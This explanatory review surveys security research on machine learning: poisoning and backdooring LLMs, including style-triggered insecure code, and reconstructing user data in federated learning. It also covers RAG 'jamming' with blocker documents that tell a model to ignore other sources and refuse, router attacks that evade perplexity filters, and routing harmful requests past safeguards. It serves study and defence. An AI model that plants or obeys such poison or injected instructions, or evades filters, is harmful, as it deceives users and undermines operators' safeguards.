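Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This worked on every model with 250 documents and on none with 100. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. The largest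 model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made little difference, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text.

That makes the 800 files of 2020 look more worrying, because an attacker might not need many more for a much larger corpus. But the comparison isn't exact, because the phrase in the 2025 study was meaningless, so nothing in the clean text contradicted the planted documents. Ordinary code contains many choices between encryption modes, and a larger corpus has more secure examples to outweigh the planted ones. A targeted attack, which depends on a line found almost nowhere else, is closer to the 2025 experiment. Anthropic said in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the result would hold for still larger models or for harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code.

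It is also unclear how much poison survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies whether planted web text can change the actions of a finished AI agent, cites the 2025 study as evidence that it does. But Souly and colleagues state that they did not test this under realistic conditions. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. They also mention earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

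*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments that planted posts in public discussions to make models favour one of two alternatives. When the posts supplied 0.1% of the training text, a model with 65 million parameters chose the promoted alternative 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without the posts. After training to follow instructions, that model kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. Larger size seems to have helped reduce the effect, which gives some reason for optimism, although even these models are small.

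In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned code-writing models with 14 to 70 billion parameters so that they write vulnerable code only for programmers who format their code in a certain style. In the strongest case, the model's code failed to check its input properly 95% of the time when the style was present, while the model's scores on ordinary coding tests fell by less than 6%. This is model poisoning, so the attacker has to persuade people to download the altered model. Tran and colleagues criticise the 2020 attack for lacking stealth because it activated whenever a programmer used encryption. That criticism applies only to the untargeted version, because the targeted version already relied on something the victim habitually writes, an idea that the formatting trigger extends.

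*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that works through the feedback users give on a model's answers. Companies use this feedback for further training, so the attacker needs neither planted files nor access to the model. After the attack, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding problems turned off a check on a website's identity.

Detection has made less progress. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) retested activation clustering and spectral signatures on three small code models, using poison that had no trigger and paired ordinary task descriptions with insecure code. Both methods did badly, even when a fifth of the training set was poisoned. A conventional scanner that searches code for known weaknesses did better. In a set of 1,200 examples, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones, or about 7%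 of the clean examples. That false-positive rate is far lower than any detector achieved in 2020, on a different and smaller test. Improta recommends the scanner as a first check.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the planted text first and the defender can then inspect both the text and the model. That advantage is much smaller while inspection misses two in five poisoned examples.

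## What did Schuster study at the Vector Institute and after co-founding Wild Moose?

At the Vector Institute, Schuster mostly studied whether methods meant to protect people's data during machine learning work. The two federated-learning papers and the vote-leakage paper below list the institute as his affiliation. Two later papers, which list Wild Moose, return to language models and describe attacks that work through the documents a system retrieves and the queries it receives.

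### Recovering data from federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of users, and each device sends back the changes that would make the model fit a small batch of its user's data. The server then averages these changes. Companies often present the method as private because the raw data stay on the device. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues showed that a server can sometimes read the data directly from the changes, and that a dishonest server can do so much more often.

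The leak comes from simple arithmetic in the model's first layer. A neuron there multiplies the input x by a list of weights w, adds a number b (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero:

y = max(w·x + b, 0)

The device sends back *gradients*, which measure how much the model's error changes when each parameter changes slightly. Call the effect of y on the error δ. If the neuron is active, meaning its output is above zero, then raising b raises y by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δ. Raising a weight raises y in proportion to the matching number in x, so the gradient for the weights is δx. The server receives both and can divide one by the other:

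δx / δ = x

Suppose x is (0.2, 0.7) and δ is −0.5. The device sends a weight gradient of (−0.10, −0.35) and a bias gradient of −0.5. The server divides the first by the second and recovers (0.2, 0.7). If x is a photograph, it recovers every pixel exactly. The division fails only if δ is zero.

A real batch contains many items, and the device averages their gradients. Items that leave the neuron inactive add nothing to either gradient. If exactly one item activates it, averaging shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so the division still recovers that item. But if a second item, (0.6, 0.1), also activates the neuron, with a δ of −0.3, the division gives (0.35, 0.475), a blend of the two items.

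The server therefore benefits from neurons that respond to only one item in a batch. Boenisch and colleagues' method, *trap weights*, makes a random half of each neuron's weights negative and gives the other half the same values, made positive and slightly smaller. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the negative weights usually outweigh the positive ones and the neuron stays inactive. Each neuron has a different random arrangement, so different neurons respond to different items.

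How much data the server recovers depends heavily on the size of the reduction. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, multiplying the positive weights by 0.99 let the server recover 45.7% of a batch. With 0.98 it recovered only 4.9%, because few neurons responded to anything, and with 0.995 only 5.5%, because most responded to several photographs at once. The server can find the right value without data of its own by first sending out an ordinary model and then tuning the trap weights on the data that leaks.

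The table shows how many items the server recovered exactly, using 1,000 neurons. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR10 contains small colour images, and IMDB contains film reviews.

| Data | Ordinary weights, batch of 100 | Trap weights, batch of 100 | Trap weights, batch of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.1% | 54.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 25.9% | 54.0% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet | 21.8% | 45.7% | 59.5% |
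| IMDB | 25.4% | 65.4% | 100% |

The abstract's figure of more than 50% for ImageNet requires a larger layer of 3,000 neurons. Even in the first column, where the server follows the rules and only looks at the gradients, it can recover a fifth or more of a batch in three of the four collections. The attack's division takes milliseconds, whereas an earlier method, which searches for an image that would produce the same gradients, took about an hour to reconstruct one CIFAR10 image imperfectly.

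The attack needs a layer in which every neuron receives the whole input. Many image models start with layers that process small patches, so the server has to set those layers to pass the image through unchanged. Layers that shrink the image also make the recovered copy less detailed. Neither kind of layer protects users much when the server chooses the model. Users could inspect the weights, but they see the model only occasionally and can't know what honest training on other people's data would have produced. The server can also send trap weights to a few users in a few rounds and train normally the rest of the time.

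Combining many updates before the server sees them helps much more. When the team averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, recovery fell from 54% to 2%.

### Filling a round with fake users

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that does this combining while letting the server learn only the average of the updates in a round, not the individual ones. Designers can add *differential privacy*, which uses random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect what an observer sees. In the distributed version, each user adds a little noise, and the total is enough to protect everyone.

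Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, found a way around the combination. The server chooses who takes part in each round, so it can select one real user and fill the other places with fake devices it controls. The fake devices send zeros, so the average contains only the real user's update. This is feasible for a large company, since Google researchers had already put 189 fake devices into the system that trains Google's phone keyboard for a research project.

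The real user's own noise still offers a little protection. To be safe alone, a user would need to add noise with a variance of σ²c², where c is the largest update the system allows and σ sets the strength of the protection. When M users split the noise between them, each adds noise with a variance of only σ²c²/(M − 1). In a round of 100 users, that is 1/99 of the variance a user would need alone, so the noise is typically about a tenth as large.

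The team tested rounds of 50 participants with 20 images each. When the other 49 participants were fake devices, the server could separate 87% of the target's images from one another according to the paper's table, or 95% according to its text. The share fell to 40% with ten real users, including the target, and to zero with 40 real users, so the server has to control most of the round.

The separated images are noisy, but the server can clean them up. Trap weights often make the same image appear in the gradients of many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000, with different noise in each copy. The server can group similar copies and average them. It can also make a few neurons produce much larger gradients than the rest, because the system limits the size of a layer's gradients as a whole rather than each neuron's. The same amount of noise then obscures those larger gradients less.

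The attack leaves the cryptography intact but violates the assumption that enough participants are honest, which users cannot check. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves without help. Adding noise this way, called *local differential privacy*, makes the trained model noticeably less accurate, so companies have little reason to adopt it. It may not always be enough either, since *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs samples despite it. The practical effect of that attack will depend on the amount of noise, since local differential privacy can be strong or weak.

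### Leaks from votes and databases

In *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022), Wang, Schuster and colleagues found a case where noise added to protect privacy causes a leak. They studied PATE, in which many models, each trained on a separate part of the private data, vote on the answer to a query. PATE adds noise to the vote counts and reveals only the winner. Anyone who repeats a query can estimate the counts from how often each answer wins. Suppose 250 models choose between two answers and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. If the models split 150 to 100, the less popular answer will win about 19% of the time, but if they split 200 to 50, only about 0.4% of the time. Without noise, the same answer would win every time and repeating the query would reveal nothing more.

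More noise made the attack more accurate in the team's experiments. Within PATE's usual limits on queries, the attack miscounted 11% of the votes on average for MNIST and 5% for photographs of house numbers. The counts can be sensitive because models tend to disagree about people from groups that are rare in their training data. In a test that predicted income, low agreement identified PhD holders with 75% precision, even though the models had no direct information about education. Half the people in that test had PhDs, compared with about 1% in the original data, so precision would be much lower in an ordinary population. The attack does not violate differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data, not the person the query is about.

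In *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2025), Schuster, Zhou and colleagues studied databases that use machine learning in components such as the index, which finds where a record is stored. They built three attacks. One revealed other people's past queries, and another added data that made an index's memory use grow exponentially, crashing it within seconds. In the third, a side channel much like those in Schuster's earlier work, a user timed queries about their own records to learn how another user's keys (the values that identify records) were distributed. The team concluded that some leakage is inherent whenever several parties share a learned component.

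### Making a retrieval system refuse

By 2024 Schuster was at Wild Moose and working with Shmatikov and Avital Shafran of the Hebrew University on RAG systems, which answer questions using documents they retrieve. Such a system computes an embedding for each document in its collection and retrieves those closest to the question's embedding. Outsiders can often add to the collection, because it may include web pages, reviews, customer feedback or network logs.

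*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attack called *jamming*, in which someone adds a single *blocker document* to the database of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system to make it refuse to answer a particular question. A business owner might use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. A refusal is less suspicious than a false answer, because language models often refuse and a refusal contains no claim to check.

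A blocker works only if the system fetches it and it then makes the model refuse to answer. The model also receives several genuine documents that may well contain the answer, and the attacker can't delete or edit them. Shafran and colleagues therefore built each blocker from two parts. The first is a copy of the question, so its embedding is close to the question's. The systems fetched these blockers more than 97% of the time, and never for unrelated questions.

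The team compared three ways of writing the second part. The simplest is a direct instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo gets up to ten attempts to write a short passage that leads a model to refuse. The team's own method is a search that starts with 50 meaningless *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each step, a program picks one position, tries 32 random replacements, and asks the RAG system the question with each version of the document. It keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to the target refusal. The search runs for up to 1,000 steps, and the attacker doesn't need to know which models the system uses.

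That could mean 32,000 queries for one blocker, with the document edited before each query. Many real systems update their collections too slowly for this, and their operators might notice someone asking the same question thousands of times. The attacker also has to know the question's exact wording, which is realistic for some business uses, such as filling in a standard questionnaire, but much less so for a public chatbot.

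The experiments used two public question sets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with two embedding models and six open language models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. The team also tested whether the blockers carried over to larger models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The search method beat the direct instruction in many settings and performed about as well as methods other researchers had developed for *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to break its safety rules.

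The direct instruction may still be enough for many attackers. Shafran and colleagues mention independent work by Chaudhari and colleagues, who found that an instruction could cause refusals without optimised text. The main advantage of the search method is that its result contains no instruction, so defences designed to catch or ignore planted instructions are less likely to stop it.

The team also found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be easier to jam. They had expected this, because jamming exploits a model's readiness to refuse when an answer might be unsafe. The correlation comes from a small number of models, but the reasoning is sound. A model that refused every question would never give a harmful answer, but it would also be completely jammed. Resistance to jamming is therefore a separate safety property and needs its own test.

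They tested defences including rewording the question or the documents, fetching more documents, and training the model to resist planted instructions. They also tried filtering by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. This filter should work best against the search method, since swapping in random tokens tends to produce gibberish. It should be much less effective against a passage by GPT-4 Turbo, which reads like ordinary prose. Schuster's next paper gives a reason not to rely on such a filter for long.

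### Changing which model answers

Many applications use an *LLM router* to save money. The router scores each query for difficulty, then sends those above a threshold to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding a short piece of text to the start of a query can push its score over the threshold. Schuster wrote the paper with his two co-authors from the jamming paper and Thomas Ristenpart of Cornell Tech.

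The attacker might want better answers without paying for them. Suppose an application charges one cent per query because it expects most queries to go to the cheap model, while the expensive model costs it three cents per query. If a user always reaches the expensive model, the application loses two cents each time. A competitor could do the same just to run up the application's bill.

The team found the added text with a search much like the one for blocker documents, changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that raised the score. The same text worked on any query and did not make the answers worse. Text prepared on one router also worked on others that the attacker could not inspect, including commercial ones. Telling the router that a query was complex did not work well, probably because many routers are small classifiers that score text without following instructions in it.

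The first versions of the added text had very high perplexity, so a filter could easily catch them. The team then changed the search to favour low perplexity as well as a high score, and the new versions evaded the filter and still worked. Schuster's team had evaded a similar filter with planted text in the 2020 work on word embeddings. Blocker documents come from the same kind of search, so an attacker could probably disguise them the same way.

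Shafran and colleagues also suggest looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often. This should catch one person who abuses the system heavily, but it would be less useful against someone with many accounts, and it could penalise people who ask hard questions.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also examined attacks in the other direction, which send a query to a weaker model. This can produce a worse answer or get a harmful request past the stronger model's safeguards. In their set of 250 harmful prompts, 76% succeeded against the weaker model and about 10% against the stronger one. They also cite a report that attackers got harmful requests past GPT-5's router just by asking for a quick reply, so plain language seems to work on some routers, at least for reaching a weaker model.

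Zhang and colleagues tested four open routers and found them most vulnerable to attacks that raise costs. One router, built on a Llama 3 model, sent the altered queries to the wrong model 100% of the time on nearly every benchmark. Their defence is a detector trained on pairs of queries to tell whether both are the same kind, normal or altered. It compares each new query with a few known normal ones and takes a majority vote. It caught all the existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average.

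The detector works much better than a perplexity filter, but there were only three published attack methods to test it on. An attacker with a copy of the detector could add it to the search, as Shafran and colleagues did with perplexity.
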